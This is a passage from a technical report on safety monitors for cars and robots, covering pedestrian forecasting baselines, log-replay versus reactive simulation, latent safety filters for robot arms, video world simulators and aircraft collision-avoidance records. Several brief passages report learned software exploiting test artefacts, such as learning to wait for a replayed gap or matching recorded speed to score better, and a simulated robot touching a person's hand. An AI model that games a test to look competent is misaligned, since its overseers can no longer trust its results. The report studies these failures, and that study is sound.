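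A longer history didn't help either. Networks that received only the most recent movement had errors of 0.41 and 0.40 metres, while the same networks with the full history had 0.42 and 0.41. People's earlier movements were so similar to their latest one that they added almost no information.

Information about other people made the forecasts slightly worse. When the networks also received the past positions of the 12 nearest neighbours, their errors rose to 0.47 and 0.45 metres. Even with the neighbours' true future positions, which no real system could have, both had an error of 0.44 metres. In one case, the feed-forward network predicted that a pedestrian would walk into people who were standing still, although it had their exact positions.

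This finding is compatible with the cafeteria experiment by Trautman and colleagues, in which a robot failed much more often when its software ignored how people would react to it, because the two studies measured different things. Most of the recorded pedestrians did not visibly adjust to anyone, so an average over all pedestrians mostly reflects them. The cafeteria robot was itself part of the crowd and often couldn't get through unless people made room.

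The 2019 result is also too old to show that constant velocity would beat a current neural network. In *Measuring What Matters*, Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) say that later learning methods predict significantly better, partly because they model interactions and allow for several possible futures. Some of these methods also use detailed road maps. Da and colleagues list constant velocity among the four predictors they evaluate, but their main table gives results only for the three learned ones. Constant velocity is still a common and sensible baseline for new methods to beat, which is how Schöller and colleagues recommended using it.

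### What an average error hides

In an example scene from Schöller and colleagues, the worst forecast was for a pedestrian who suddenly turned sharply. They point out that nobody could have predicted the turn from the person's earlier movement. The model also can't follow someone who walks in a gradual curve, although extending the curve would be risky too, because people often straighten up or turn back the other way.

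A car's safety monitor needs to allow for sudden turns by pedestrians, but these rare events hardly affect a forecasting model's average error. Suppose a pedestrian is walking at 1.4 metres per second along a pavement, one metre from the road. Just after the last observation, the pedestrian turns at a right angle and enters the road 0.7 seconds later. The constant-velocity model predicts that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement, and its error averages 5.1 metres over the 4.8 seconds after the turn. If one pedestrian in a thousand does this, those turns add about 5 millimetres to the model's average error.

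A model that predicted every one of these turns perfectly would still have a higher average error than constant velocity if its forecasts for everyone else were a centimetre worse. The average errors of constant velocity and RED differed by 5 centimetres, ten times what the turns contribute, so the comparison is almost no help in judging which is safer near a road.

Average error also ignores the direction of a mistake and whether it affects the car's safety. The monitor may brake unnecessarily if a forecast places a pedestrian half a metre too close to the car's path, or fail to brake when it should if the forecast places them half a metre too far away. Average error treats both the same as a half-metre mistake about someone 50 metres away whom the car will never meet.

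Because constant velocity is a nominal simplification, a monitor that uses it needs a safety margin. A margin of 0.83 metres, the average error after 4.8 seconds, would not cover anyone whose position was mispredicted by more than that. A conservative forecast that allowed for any movement at up to 2 metres per second would need a circle with a radius of 9.6 metres after the same time. Most of the extra distance covers movements people rarely make.

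### Forecast accuracy and driving performance

A car forecasts other people's motion to decide what to do, so engineers could judge a forecast by how well the car drives with it, as well as by its accuracy. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the two measures agree.

A recorded dataset can't show how a forecast would change the traffic around the car. In the recording, the car carrying the sensors always does what its driver did that day. On the road, a forecast changes what the car does, which changes what everybody else does. Suppose the software predicts that a neighbouring car will pull in ahead. The car brakes, a gap opens, and the neighbour takes it. With a different forecast, the car would have kept its speed and the neighbour would have stayed put. Either forecast can turn out to be right in the situation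 it creates, but a recording contains only one of those situations.

Tran and colleagues used a simulator with real-world maps, in which cars, cyclists and pedestrians respond to the tested car. They ran eight forecasting methods, each in 50 scenes per experiment, with two planners. The simple planner made one forecast per step and treated it as certain. The sophisticated one allowed for uncertainty and for how other road users would respond. The driving score averaged safety, speed and smoothness. Because the sophisticated planner rarely caused collisions, the safety part measured how often anything came within a metre of the car.

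Average error on recorded data had no significant correlation with driving performance under either planner. With the sophisticated planner, larger errors tended to go with better driving. The researchers also measured each method's error during the simulated drives, where other road users responded to the car, and this error correlated much more closely with driving performance. By their calculation, the switch from recorded data to simulated drives accounted for 77 percent of the mismatch between prediction error and driving performance with the simple planner and 70 percent with the sophisticated one.

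Computing time explained part of what remained. The sophisticated planner needs many forecasts to compare possible actions, so with a slow forecasting method it can compare fewer actions before it has to act. The table shows driving scores (higher is better) with this planner for some of the methods, first in real time and then with the simulation slowed down to give the planner more time to compute.

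| Forecasting method | Time per forecast | Real time | 10 times as long | 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| Recurrent network | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT, a map-based network | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.224 s | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

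Constant velocity gave the best driving in real time. When the planner had 30 times as long, the networks almost matched it, and the recurrent one did slightly better. The simple models therefore did well here mainly because they run fast, as is the case for many safety monitors. With 50 scenes per method, the differences in the last column are too small to support firm conclusions. Constant acceleration did best in that column, although it had more than twice the error of constant velocity on the recorded pedestrians in 2019.

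These scores combine safety with speed and smoothness, so a car can make up for coming too close to people by driving faster and more smoothly. The simulator also gave the software everyone's exact position. Computers have become faster since 2023, so taking 0.024 seconds to compute a forecast is less of a handicap now.

Da and colleagues kept the forecasting method fixed and compared its error with driving quality across 9,059 real-world scenes. For all three learned methods, lower error went with somewhat worse driving, with correlations between −0.34 and −0.40. The correlation between accuracy and collisions was close to zero. These results don't show that accurate forecasts cause worse driving. One possible explanation is that some scenes are easy to forecast but slow to drive through. In a traffic jam, for example, a forecast that nobody will move is usually right, but the car makes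 little progress.

They argue that the usefulness of a forecast depends on the scene. On a quiet motorway, the planner mainly needs an accurate position, but at a busy junction it needs forecasts that cover everything the other driver might plausibly do, including an unlikely turn. Their measure therefore rewards accuracy in simple scenes and variety in critical ones, and a neural network classifies each scene. The measure correlated positively with driving quality for all three methods, but only at 0.18 to 0.27. Rewarding variety in every scene gave erratic results, with correlations of about −0.59 for two methods and 0.61 for the third. The argument about junctions is convincing, but the scene-dependent measure's correlations are too weak to support a confident choice of forecasting method.

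### Scoring a plan in a short simulation

Many recent driving systems go directly from camera images to a planned path, so developers often test the plan instead of the forecasts behind it. The traditional test measures how far the plan is from the path the human driver took. A more thorough test simulates the plan for a few seconds and checks the result for collisions and other faults.

In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results to see which test better predicts driving in a longer simulation. They took the longer-simulation scores from Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 short routes in which the other road users react. They compared the order in which each test ranked the driving systems. A rank correlation of 1 means that two orders are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

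Across the seven systems, distance from the human's path had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the driving score. The correlation is negative, as it should be if staying closer to the human's path goes with better driving, but it is not statistically significant (p = 0.43). The system closest to the human's path was the second-worst driver. With only seven systems, the correlation would have to be about 0.79 in size to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

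The richer score comes from NAVSIM, which simulates each plan for four seconds. It combines five parts:

no collision × staying on the road × (5 × time-to-collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress)/12

The first two parts multiply everything else, so a plan that causes a collision or leaves the road can score zero. Across eight systems, this score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score (p = 0.002).

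The result is strong, but the sample is small, and a standard approximation gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.5 to 0.98. The systems also differed in their sensors, networks and training data, and a system's Bench2Drive score can change by about 5 points between runs. The comparison with the traditional test is also inexact, because it used a partly different group of systems and a stricter version of the driving score.

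For safety, the separate parts of the score are more informative than the total. Progress along the route had the highest correlation with the driving score, at 0.83. The correlation was 0.59 for time-to-collision and 0.45 for avoiding collisions, which is not significant with eight systems. One reason for the low correlation is that all eight scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 on avoiding collisions, so there was little difference to rank. Another is that Bench2Drive penalises slow driving. SafeDrive had the best results for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time-to-collision, but came fifth in the driving score. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution, because it loses points when it drives too slowly or runs out of time.

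A correlation of 0.90 is therefore strong evidence that the richer score can identify systems that complete their routes promptly without too many faults, but much weaker evidence that it can identify the safest system.

### Cars that repeat their recorded motion

NAVSIM's four-second simulation uses log replay, in which other road users repeat their recorded motion whatever the tested car does. This is a kind of frozen-environment assumption. Fraichard's criteria don't rule out this problem, because they require a forecast of how others will move but don't require that forecast to depend on what the robot does.

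Log replay is fully accurate if the tested car drives just as the human did, and becomes less accurate as the car departs from the human's path or speed. Suppose a recorded car drove at 10 metres per second, with another car following 15 metres behind at the same speed. The tested software takes the first car's place and drives at 8 metres per second. A real driver behind it would normally slow down, but the replayed follower keeps its recorded speed, closes the gap at 2 metres per second, and hits the tested car after 7.5 seconds.

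In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. AETHER is a simulator that reconstructs real street scenes from recordings and generates the camera and laser data that a car would receive if it left its recorded path. The researchers tested four driving systems in 55 scenes, with episodes lasting up to 12 seconds. They ran each episode twice from the same starting point, once with log replay and once with traffic that reacts, which gave 656 pairs.

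Under log replay, 39 to 47 percent of episodes ended in a collision, depending on the driving system. Most of these collisions were not the tested car's fault. The study counts a collision as the car's fault unless the car is stationary or a faster vehicle hits it from behind. When another vehicle was involved and the tested car was not at fault, 98 percent of collisions were rear-end collisions. Only 6 percent followed hard braking by the tested car.

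| Episodes with a collision, out of 656 | Log replay | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Not the tested car's fault | 195 | 9 |
| The tested car's fault | 113 | 139 |

With reactive traffic, almost all the collisions that were not the tested car's fault disappeared. In one pair of episodes, a replayed car rear-ended the slower tested car after 5.75 seconds. When the rear car could react, it braked, and the episode ran to its time limit.

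The increase in at-fault collisions is less certain. The paper's abstract states that log replay undercounts them, and the number rose for all four systems. But the overall increase was 4 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a decrease of 2 points to an increase of 10. The experiment therefore doesn't clearly show that replay undercounts at-fault collisions, although it does clearly show that replay counts collisions against cars that didn't cause them.

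The reactive traffic is also a simple model. Each vehicle follows its recorded route and speed, never changes lanes, and brakes according to a standard car-following formula when something is in its way. The simulator also adds vehicles where traffic is thin, so the two conditions differ in more than whether the traffic reacts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether their traffic behaves like real drivers. Simulated drivers who respond within a quarter of a second and are never distracted are probably better than real ones at avoiding the car ahead. If so, the real figure lies between 9 and 195.

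The choice of traffic can affect whether a test ends in a collision. When the researchers replaced their traffic with three simple car-following vehicles, about half of the episodes switched from collision to no collision or the reverse. The overall score of one driving system, UniAD, rose from 0.44 to 0.59. The replacement changed both the amount of traffic and its behaviour, so it is impossible to tell which mattered more.

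Log replay was more reliable for some purposes. It ranked the four driving systems in the same order as reactive traffic did, though the differences between adjacent systems were too small to be sure of. Scripted road users also worked reasonably well in tests where a pedestrian or cyclist entered the lane in front of the car. The car hit 16 percent of scripted pedestrians and 20 percent of reactive ones, and 14 percent of scripted cyclists and 7 percent of reactive ones. Someone who has just entered the lane close to a moving car can do little to avoid it, so the outcome probably depends mostly on the car.

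Some researchers prefer log replay for tests because it is repeatable. Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, argue that with reactive traffic, test results would depend on the quality of the traffic model as well as the quality of the tested software. They train their software with a mixture of reactive and replayed vehicles but test it with log replay alone. In those tests, this training reduced collisions by up to 27 percent on one dataset and 79.5 percent at busy junctions in another. The AETHER results make such figures harder to interpret, because if a test counts rear-end collisions by replayed cars, software can improve its result just by keeping closer to the recorded driver's speed.

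Yadav and Meisen also describe how log replay can make driving look easier than it is. A human driver who merged onto a busy road may have had to negotiate for a gap. In the replay, the gap opens at the same moment every time, whatever the tested car does. Software can learn to wait for that gap and appear to merge well, even though the other driver might not let it in on a real road.

### Simulated drivers that react

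Neural networks trained on recorded traffic can also control the vehicles around the car being tested in a simulation. Researchers usually judge these networks by realism, meaning how closely the simulated traffic resembles the recording. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether realistic traffic also reacts well when the tested car does something that isn't in the recording.

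The researchers built 2,636 eight-second scenarios in which the tested car turns a different way, takes a different position on the road or drives at a different speed from the recorded car. A driving program generated the new paths, and people checked that each one was physically possible and that other drivers could reasonably avoid a conflict. With log replay, 83 percent of the scenarios led to a collision. The researchers deliberately chose paths that would conflict with the recorded traffic, so this figure is not a natural collision rate.

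The table compares six traffic models. Position error measures realism, and a lower error means the traffic stays closer to the recording. The other columns give the average number of vehicles per scenario that are at fault for hitting the tested car, first when the traffic model also controls the tested car and then when the car follows its new path.

| Traffic model | Position error | Collisions when the model controls every vehicle | Collisions when the tested car is independent |
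|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 2.55 m | 0.078 | 0.146 |
| CTG | 1.94 m | 0.253 | 0.620 |
| VBD | 1.16 m | 0.082 | 0.228 |
| TrajTok | 0.83 m | 0.010 | 0.141 |
| SMART | 0.80 m | 0.013 | 0.142 |
| CATK | 0.80 m | 0.010 | 0.143 |

Log replay produced 0.98 of these collisions per scenario, so all six models reacted to some extent. But the more realistic models did not reliably react better. MTR was the least realistic by position error, yet it had about as few collisions as the three most realistic models and a quarter as many as CTG. MTR did worse in other ways, with more near-collisions and more vehicles leaving the road. Among the other five models, the more realistic ones generally had fewer collisions, so Zhang and colleagues are right to say only that better realism does not necessarily mean better reactions.

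Collisions rose by a factor of 11 to 15 for the three most realistic models when the tested car became independent. A model that controls every vehicle can coordinate them all, but an independent car may not follow the model's plan. The new paths were also chosen to create conflicts, so part of the increase comes from harder situations.

Traffic generally reacted better when the model updated its plans more often, because this gave it more recent information about what the tested car was doing. But frequent updates can worsen results in tests of realism, because small errors build up with each new plan. A developer who tunes traffic for realism may therefore make it less responsive.

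Even the best models caused about one collision in every seven scenarios, and careful drivers could have avoided these collisions. Developers who test driving software in traffic simulated by these models will see some crashes that are little help in judging the software.

### When the error is a false alarm and when it is a missed failure

Both log replay and constant velocity leave out how people change their behaviour. The simplified model produces a false alarm if the missing change would have prevented a collision, and it misses a failure if the change would have caused one.

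| What the model assumes | What the person really does | Error |
|---|---|---|
| The car behind keeps its recorded speed | Brakes for a slower car | False alarm |
| Another driver opens a gap, as in the recording | Keeps the gap closed | Missed failure |
| A pedestrian walking towards the road keeps going | Stops at the kerb | False alarm |
| A pedestrian standing at the kerb stays there | Steps into the road | Missed failure |

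Assuming that pedestrians move at constant velocity can make a monitor brake unnecessarily or warn too late. Suppose a pedestrian is 2 metres from the kerb and walking towards the road at 1.4 metres per second, and a car will reach the same point in 2.5 seconds. A constant-velocity monitor predicts that the person will be 1.5 metres into the road by then, so it brakes. Most pedestrians in this position stop and wait, so the braking is usually unnecessary. For someone who is already waiting, the same monitor predicts no movement and gives no warning until the person has started to cross.

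The effect of a simplified model also depends on what it is used for. In a car's monitor, assuming that other drivers never slow down usually makes the car too cautious, as with the prototypes that gave up on merging. In a simulated test, traffic that never slows down can hit a car that merged reasonably, and developers may then try to fix software that had nothing wrong with it. None of these experiments put a car on a public road, so they provide no direct evidence about real crashes caused by wrong forecasts.

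Designers can make a monitor's model conservative, for instance by assuming that anyone standing at the kerb might step out. Designers of a simulator have no equally safe choice, because good software fails the test if the simulated drivers never make way, and dangerous software passes if they always do.

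## Robot tasks in which harm is not a collision

The monitors described so far predict where objects will be and check whether they will touch. That check is of little use for a kitchen robot arm, which has to touch objects to do its job. An arm that lifts an open bag of sweets by its closed end can avoid every obstacle and still empty the bag onto the table.

A geometric monitor stores each object as a rigid shape with a position and an orientation. Hsu and colleagues define failure as a set of states the system must never enter, so engineers can only forbid what the state describes. If the monitor stores a mug as a cylinder, engineers can't forbid spills, because the state doesn't include the mug's contents. The state also doesn't include a pan's temperature, and a paper bag's shape doesn't determine when it will tear. Toppling is a partial exception, because the state shows a fallen block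 as a change in orientation. But to predict the fall, the monitor would also need the block's weight, its friction with the table and the force of the push.

A wider safety margin doesn't fix this. A margin of five centimetres around the mug would stop the robot from picking it up, and without the margin the monitor would allow any tilt. Engineers could forbid tilts above 20 degrees, which might be enough for some jobs. But that rule would also prevent the robot from pouring, and it would miss spills from a full mug held level when the arm stops suddenly. A better rule would have to account for how full the mug is. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) describes this as a general limit of safety filters, which need the state, the action and the constraint in a form they can evaluate.

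### Safety filters inside a learned world model

Engineers can let a neural network learn the variables from camera images instead of choosing them by hand. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built a monitor this way in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, and they call it a latent safety filter.

1. An encoder compresses the camera images into a list of numbers, called the latent state. In one simulated task the list had 544 numbers.
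2. A second network learns from recordings how each action changes the latent state. Together, the two networks form the learned world model.
3. People label the images that show a failure, such as sweets on the table. A classifier learns to give these states a negative score and safe states a positive one.
4. The software computes which states can still avoid failure.
5. While the robot works, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action one step ahead. If failure would then be unavoidable or nearly so, the filter substitutes the safest action it knows.

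The fourth step uses the equation

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)}

where z is the latent state, ℓ(z) is the classifier's score, z′ is the predicted next state, and the maximum is over all available actions. V is the worst score the robot will reach if it always chooses the best action. A negative V therefore means that failure is unavoidable according to the model, and the other states are the model's version of recoverable states. The software approximates V by trial and error inside the model, so the robot doesn't have to spill anything more at this stage.

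In one simulated task, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not to knock them over. In one recording, the classifier detected a failure at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen, but V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 runs, the robot's control program knocked over a red block 36 percent of the time on its own and 20 percent of the time with the filter. The program's success rate rose from 64 to 80 percent with the filter. Another filter, which estimates the risk of failure, reduced failures to 22 percent at its stricter setting, but the robot then completed the task in only 8 percent of runs.

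The researchers also tested a real robot arm with an open bag of Skittles. They trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, including 150 in which sweets spilled. They deliberately trained a bad control program on demonstrations that lifted a sealed bag by its closed end. With an open bag, this program spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills involved a single sweet, while the unfiltered program often spilled most of the bag. The filter did not hinder a well-trained program, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without it.

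When a person controlled the arm, the filter blocked a sharp upward pull on the bag's closed end, slowed side-to-side movements, and allowed a lift by the open end. The gripper was touching the bag in all three cases, so a distance check could not have distinguished them.

### Safe predictions for unsafe actions

Nakamura and colleagues also replayed a motion known to cause spills with bags that weren't in the model's training data. The filter prevented spills from Skittles bags of other colours but not from the stiffer bags of two kinds of M&M's. With one of these, the filter intervened before the spill but couldn't prevent it. The researchers suspect that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar, but the network that predicts motion hadn't been trained on how stiffer bags move.

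Gaps in the data can also cause false alarms. When the researchers trained a car model on data with no right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision. The opposite error, classifying an unsafe state as safe, is more dangerous. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) defines hallucination as output that looks plausible but is disconnected from reality. It can begin in the encoder, in the prediction of the next state or in the reconstruction of the image, and later stages amplify earlier errors.

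Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the example of a model trained on data in which a simulated car never entered a forbidden area. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove into that area, its images showed the car jumping to a safe place outside it. A safety filter that uses this model will allow the car to drive in. Searching for the safest action makes the problem worse, because the search favours actions whose safety the model overestimates.

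To fix this, they train several small networks to predict the next latent state from the same recordings. The predictions usually agree where there is plenty of data and disagree where there is little. The filter treats strong disagreement as a failure to avoid, like a spill. It has to assess the state and action together, because a hallucinated next state can look familiar.

The researchers set the disagreement threshold using recordings held back from training, so that the filter would rarely flag familiar motion. This doesn't guarantee that the networks will disagree about every unfamiliar danger.

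The filter was tested in a simulated task where a robot pulls the middle block out of a stack of three and the top block has to land on the bottom one. The table gives results for two control programs, one trained by trial and error and one trained to imitate successful demonstrations.

| Control program | Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error | None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
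| Trial and error | Original latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Trial and error | With uncertainty check | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Imitation | None | 52% | 44% | 4% |
| Imitation | Original latent filter | 42% | 51% | 7% |
| Imitation | With uncertainty check | 57% | 15% | 28% |

The original filter made the imitation program worse, presumably by replacing workable actions with ones the model overrated. The uncertainty check reduced failures for both programs, but with it, the imitation program left more than a quarter of its runs unfinished.

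The difference was much larger on a real robot playing Jenga. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded motions that had brought the tower down. With the original filter, 82 percent of the replays still ended in failure, but only 8 percent did with the uncertainty check. Every replayed motion was dangerous, so the test measured missed failures but not false alarms. A person playing with the filter running could still tilt and extract blocks, but the researchers report no false-alarm rate. They used the same arrangement of blocks throughout.

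The check is most useful when data is scarce. In a simulated driving task, the researchers gave the model 1,000 safe drives and a varying number of random ones, some of which ended in failure. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the filter's accuracy on safe states and its accuracy on unsafe states.

| Random drives in the training data | Original filter | With uncertainty check |
|---|---|---|
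| 0 | 50% | 84% |
| 50 | 84% | 93% |
| 500 | 97% | 97% |

With no random drives, the original filter was no better than a coin toss. With 500, the uncertainty check made no difference.

The networks can also all make the same wrong prediction, since they learn from the same recordings. Two papers propose other ways to catch such errors. *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares the model's predictions with later sensor readings and adjusts the safety score to account for the error. *MEND* (2026) looks for the wrong part of a predicted scene and corrects it. Like the speed check in the car with weak brakes, comparing predictions with observations can reveal an error too late, for example when the first visible error is the spill itself.

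### Dangers the camera doesn't show

More recordings don't help if the sensors can't detect the danger. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the filter had to lift the pan before the wax got hotter than 72°C. With both a thermal camera and an ordinary one, the filter did so in all 20 trials. With only the ordinary camera, it left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of 20 trials.

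A third model received only ordinary images but had to reconstruct the thermal images too during training. It had no thermal camera during the test, yet its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The filter tended to intervene earlier than necessary, and at widely varying temperatures. The training had apparently taught the model that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but the model still couldn't determine how hot the wax was.

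In a second experiment, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could show a spill but not whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model put the probability of a spill below 20 percent for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor in the gripper made this mistake once.

Kim and colleagues then recalibrated both filters to let through about 12 percent of spills. At that rate, the camera-only filter had to block any movement with a predicted spill probability of 2 percent or more, while the threshold for the filter with touch was 24 percent.

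| | Pours allowed, full bottle | Pours allowed, empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both filters missed the same share of spills. But the camera-only filter prevented most spills by blocking most pours, and it allowed almost the same share of pours whether the bottle was full or empty.

### Visible obstacles that the model drops

A learned model can also lose information that the camera captures. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, simulated a ball moving through a maze containing a block that was clearly visible in the images. They created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. A filter that used the planner's latent state made the same decision for both scenes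 in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116.

The encoder had learned to produce states from which the next state was easy to predict, and it could do this without recording the block. This omission is like that of the mug's contents, but harder to notice, because nobody chose to leave the block out and the latent state is a list of numbers.

To measure the effect of such omissions, the researchers group similar combinations of state and action into cells. If a cell contains nine safe actions and one dangerous one, a filter that makes a single decision per cell can block the dangerous action only by blocking all ten. The overlap is the share of all safe actions that lie in cells with at least one dangerous action, and is therefore the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter must block to let through no dangerous action in the data. The overlap was 96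 to 97 percent for the planner's latent state but 44 to 46 percent for a separate encoder trained only to recognise danger. These figures depend on the size of the cells.

The filters in the next test could make different decisions within the same cell. The researchers calibrated each filter to accept about 2 percent of dangerous actions.

| Latent state used by the filter | Dangerous actions accepted | Dangerous actions involving the block accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
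|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's own | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| Planner's, with danger labels added to its training | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three filters met the 2 percent target, within the margin of error. But the first accepted more than 15 percent of the dangerous actions that involved the block. The overall figure doesn't show this because most dangers came from the walls. With the separate encoder, the ball reached as many goals as it did without a filter, and the share of runs that ended in a collision fell from 48 to 7 percent. Mootz and colleagues tested only one maze and one world model, so a separate encoder may not always have such a large advantage.

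### Testing robots in generated video

Some world models generate full video instead of a compact latent state, so people can watch the predicted outcome. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) uses such a model to test robot control programs without a robot. The team adapted the video generator Veo 2 to take an image of a scene and a sequence of planned arm positions, then generate the matching views from four cameras. The control program chooses its next movements based on the generated images, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. People watch the resulting video and judge whether the robot succeeded.

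The team compared these predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots, using eight versions of a control program and five tasks, such as putting grapes into a box. In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the versions accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were lower. A developer could therefore use the predictions to choose between two versions, but not to estimate how often either would fail.

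The researchers also changed the background, added small or large soft toys as distractions, or asked the robot to handle an unfamiliar object. For the best version of the program, the simulator correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would cause the most trouble and distractions the least. The correlation between predicted and real success across these changes was high, at 0.86, but could be chance with so few conditions. The predictions were less useful for comparing versions on unfamiliar objects, because every version did badly.

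The simulator modeled contact poorly, especially with small objects. In one video, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. Such errors may explain why the predicted success rates were too low, since a glitch is more likely to spoil a task than to complete it. They also make the simulator less useful for studying spilling, tearing and toppling, which depend on contact. Its eight-second videos are also too short to show slow harms such as overheating.

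The team found some dangerous behaviour in the simulator. When told to grab a red block quickly, the robot reached for it and touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so with a pair of scissors still inside. The team reproduced both behaviours with real props, which shows that the simulator can reveal real dangers, but they don't report how many it misses. A miss matters more when someone uses the video to preview an action, because an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable, as *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out.

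### Hand-written and learned models compared

Hand-written models are much faster than learned ones. Pek and Althoff's check for cars took less than 0.3 milliseconds, while the Skittles filter ran 15 times a second, or every 67 milliseconds. Seo and colleagues' version needs up to 100 milliseconds on an ordinary desktop computer to predict the next state and its uncertainty. That is fast enough for a robot that handles sweets or wooden blocks but slow for a car, which travels 2 metres in that time at 20 metres per second.

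Learned models cover harms that nobody knows how to specify by hand, provided that the sensors can detect them and the training data includes them or similar ones. Collecting that data means causing failures, such as the 150 spills for the Skittles filter and 90 failed attempts at Jenga. Causing failures is acceptable with sweets but not with boiling water or people. The original filter also needs a new safety computation for each new kind of failure. *AnySafe* (2025) removes this step by letting a person use an image during operation to specify the failure to avoid.

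Hand-written models allow much stronger proofs. The Simplex proof rules out every failure the model describes, as long as the model is right. Nakamura and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for their filter, because the world model, the classifier and the computation of V can all be wrong. Mootz and colleagues prove a statistical guarantee. If the backup action works and new dangerous actions resemble those used for calibration, the filter accepts a dangerous action with a probability of at most 2 percent. If a planner proposes 20 dangerous actions and the errors are independent, the chance that the filter accepts at least one could be as high as a third. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on random actions, and they leave extending the guarantee to the actions a planner proposes to future work.

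Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose combining the two approaches. Neural networks would turn camera images into a list of objects, properties and relations, and conventional software would check plans against that list. Engineers can inspect the list and prove things about the rules applied to it, which is very hard to do with a large neural network. But the networks can still fill in the list wrongly, and the list may leave out a property that matters. If a bottle is listed as upright and closed but its cap is loose, the software will miss the risk of a spill unless someone included cap tightness as a property.

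## The record of collision-avoidance systems in aircraft

Aircraft have used two monitors with simple world models for years. Auto GCAS keeps fighters from hitting the ground, and the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) warns airline pilots about other aircraft. Their records are the best field evidence that such monitors can work, although a collision near Washington in 2025 exposed a serious gap in TCAS.

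### The Auto GCAS count

The latest Air Force figure dates from June 2023, when Castrejon reported that Auto GCAS had saved 13 lives and 12 aircraft. Lockheed Martin developed the system with the Air Force and NASA, and in December 2026 the head of its Israeli business told a conference that the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Either there were no rescues in the three and a half years between these reports or nobody updated the figure.

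Sources also disagree about which aircraft the count covers. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes all 12 rescues to F-16s. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* lists 11 pilots saved in F-16s and one in an F-22, and mentions two more F-22 incidents that involved the system. It also reports that the Air Force had fitted the software to all its active F-22s, nearly all its F-35As and about two-thirds of its F-16s. Israel is now buying the system for its F-16s, and Aviation Week reports that the US Navy plans to install it on the Super Hornet and the Growler.

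Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that flying into the ground accounts for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths.

At least one of the rescues is very hard to attribute to anything but Auto GCAS. In the 2016 dive described earlier, the student was unconscious. Before Auto GCAS acted, a recorded voice in the cockpit had warned him about the altitude and an instructor in another aircraft had radioed three times, without effect. Hobbs and colleagues report that the system recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground, a distance the jet would have covered in about three seconds at the dive's average speed.

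### Unwanted activations and crashes

The official counts include only rescues, so they can't be used to calculate the rate of unwanted activations in service. The evidence on false alarms is indirect. The Air Force's design rules require the system to activate only when needed to prevent a ground collision, according to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*. In 2019, a test pilot flew an F-35C low through West Virginia to check for false warnings, but Castrejon doesn't report the results.

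Development tests provide better evidence about the recovery itself. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. If the recoveries were independent, this would put the failure rate below about 0.2 percent with 95 percent confidence. But the figure covers only recoveries the system started, so it doesn't measure how often the system would fail to start one.

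In 2001, Major Aaron George and the photographer Judson Brohmer died when their jet, which didn't have the system, flew into the ground. A squadron commander quoted by Air Force Reserve Command said that an automatic recovery could have saved them. The official counts don't list any crashes in which the system was switched off or acted too late, which makes it hard to calculate a success rate.

### What Auto GCAS leaves out

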